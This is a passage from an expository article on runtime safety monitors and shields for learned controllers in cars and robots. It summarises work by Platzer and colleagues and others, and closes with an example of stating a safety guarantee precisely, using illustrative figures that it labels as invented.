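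*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the chain of proofs to the program that runs on the machine and tested the resulting monitors on commodity robot hardware. Given these proofs, the only thing left to check during operation is whether the physical world still matches the model.

When the alarm comes, the system usually switches to the fallback controller. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety after the switch only if the deviation from the model has a known limit. If braking deceleration never falls below 6 m/s², for instance, the shield can keep enough distance to stop at that rate. Without such a limit, the fallback can reduce harm but cannot guarantee a safe stop.

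Fulton and Platzer tried a different response in 2018. Once the monitor's check failed, their agent could choose any action, because the list of safe actions came from a model that was now wrong. In a test that shifted the car's relative position by 2 units in 5 per cent of steps, the trained policy crashed from between 3 and 7 starting states, while the unshielded one crashed from more than 10,000. With shifts in half of the steps, it crashed 41 times, or 34 if the agent earned a reward for returning to states that fit the model. These are good results for a simple simulation, but no proof guarantees safety while the agent chooses freely. On a road, braking is the better response unless the fault makes braking dangerous.

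Preparing several models in advance is safer. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) allows only actions that are safe under every model still in use, and discards a model once an observation contradicts it. A car travelling at 20 m/s with a dry-road model (braking at 8 m/s²) and a wet-road model (braking at 4 m/s²) would at first stay at least 50 metres from an obstacle. If a brake test gave 7.9 m/s², the car could discard the wet-road model and come within 25 metres. The agent can choose actions partly to find out which models are wrong. The guarantee requires one model to be right throughout, so a car driving from a dry road onto a wet one must restore the discarded model before it gets there. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) extends the 2018 framework with sound ways to infer the unknown parts of a model during operation.

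A learned filter can monitor its own uncertainty in place of a verified model, which it doesn't have. The filter in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) halts the robot if even the corrected action leaves the prediction too uncertain. The paper's example is a robot arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga, where halting is usually harmless, unlike on a motorway.

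### Stating the guarantee

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) asks developers to report where the system can stop, which states are safe, how much control it has, the maximum delay and the sensors it depends on. It also argues that a proof about an abstract model, robustness to bounded disturbances and success on hardware should not share one unqualified safety label. An overclaimed statement for the example car would break both rules:

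> Our driving agent is provably safe. It had no collisions in 1,000 tests.

A better statement names the hazard, the conditions and the evidence. The test results here are invented for illustration.

> With the shield on, the car will not hit a stationary obstacle in its lane at speeds up to 20 m/s if four conditions hold. The shield must find a safe action before the agent takes control. The brakes must deliver at least 7.4 m/s² within 0.1 seconds of a command. The sensors must detect every obstacle within 50 metres, with an error of at most 0.5 metres and a delay of at most 0.1 seconds. The brake controller must brake fully by itself if 0.1 seconds pass without a verified command. The proof covers the shield's calculations but not the detection software, moving road users or people who step out from hidden areas. In 300,000 independent simulated episodes that met these conditions, the car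 had no collisions, so with 95 per cent confidence its collision rate in such episodes is below 1 in 100,000. When the simulated brakes delivered only 6 m/s², the car hit obstacles at up to 8.7 m/s. The brake monitor detects this fault only during hard braking, which may be too late to prevent a collision.
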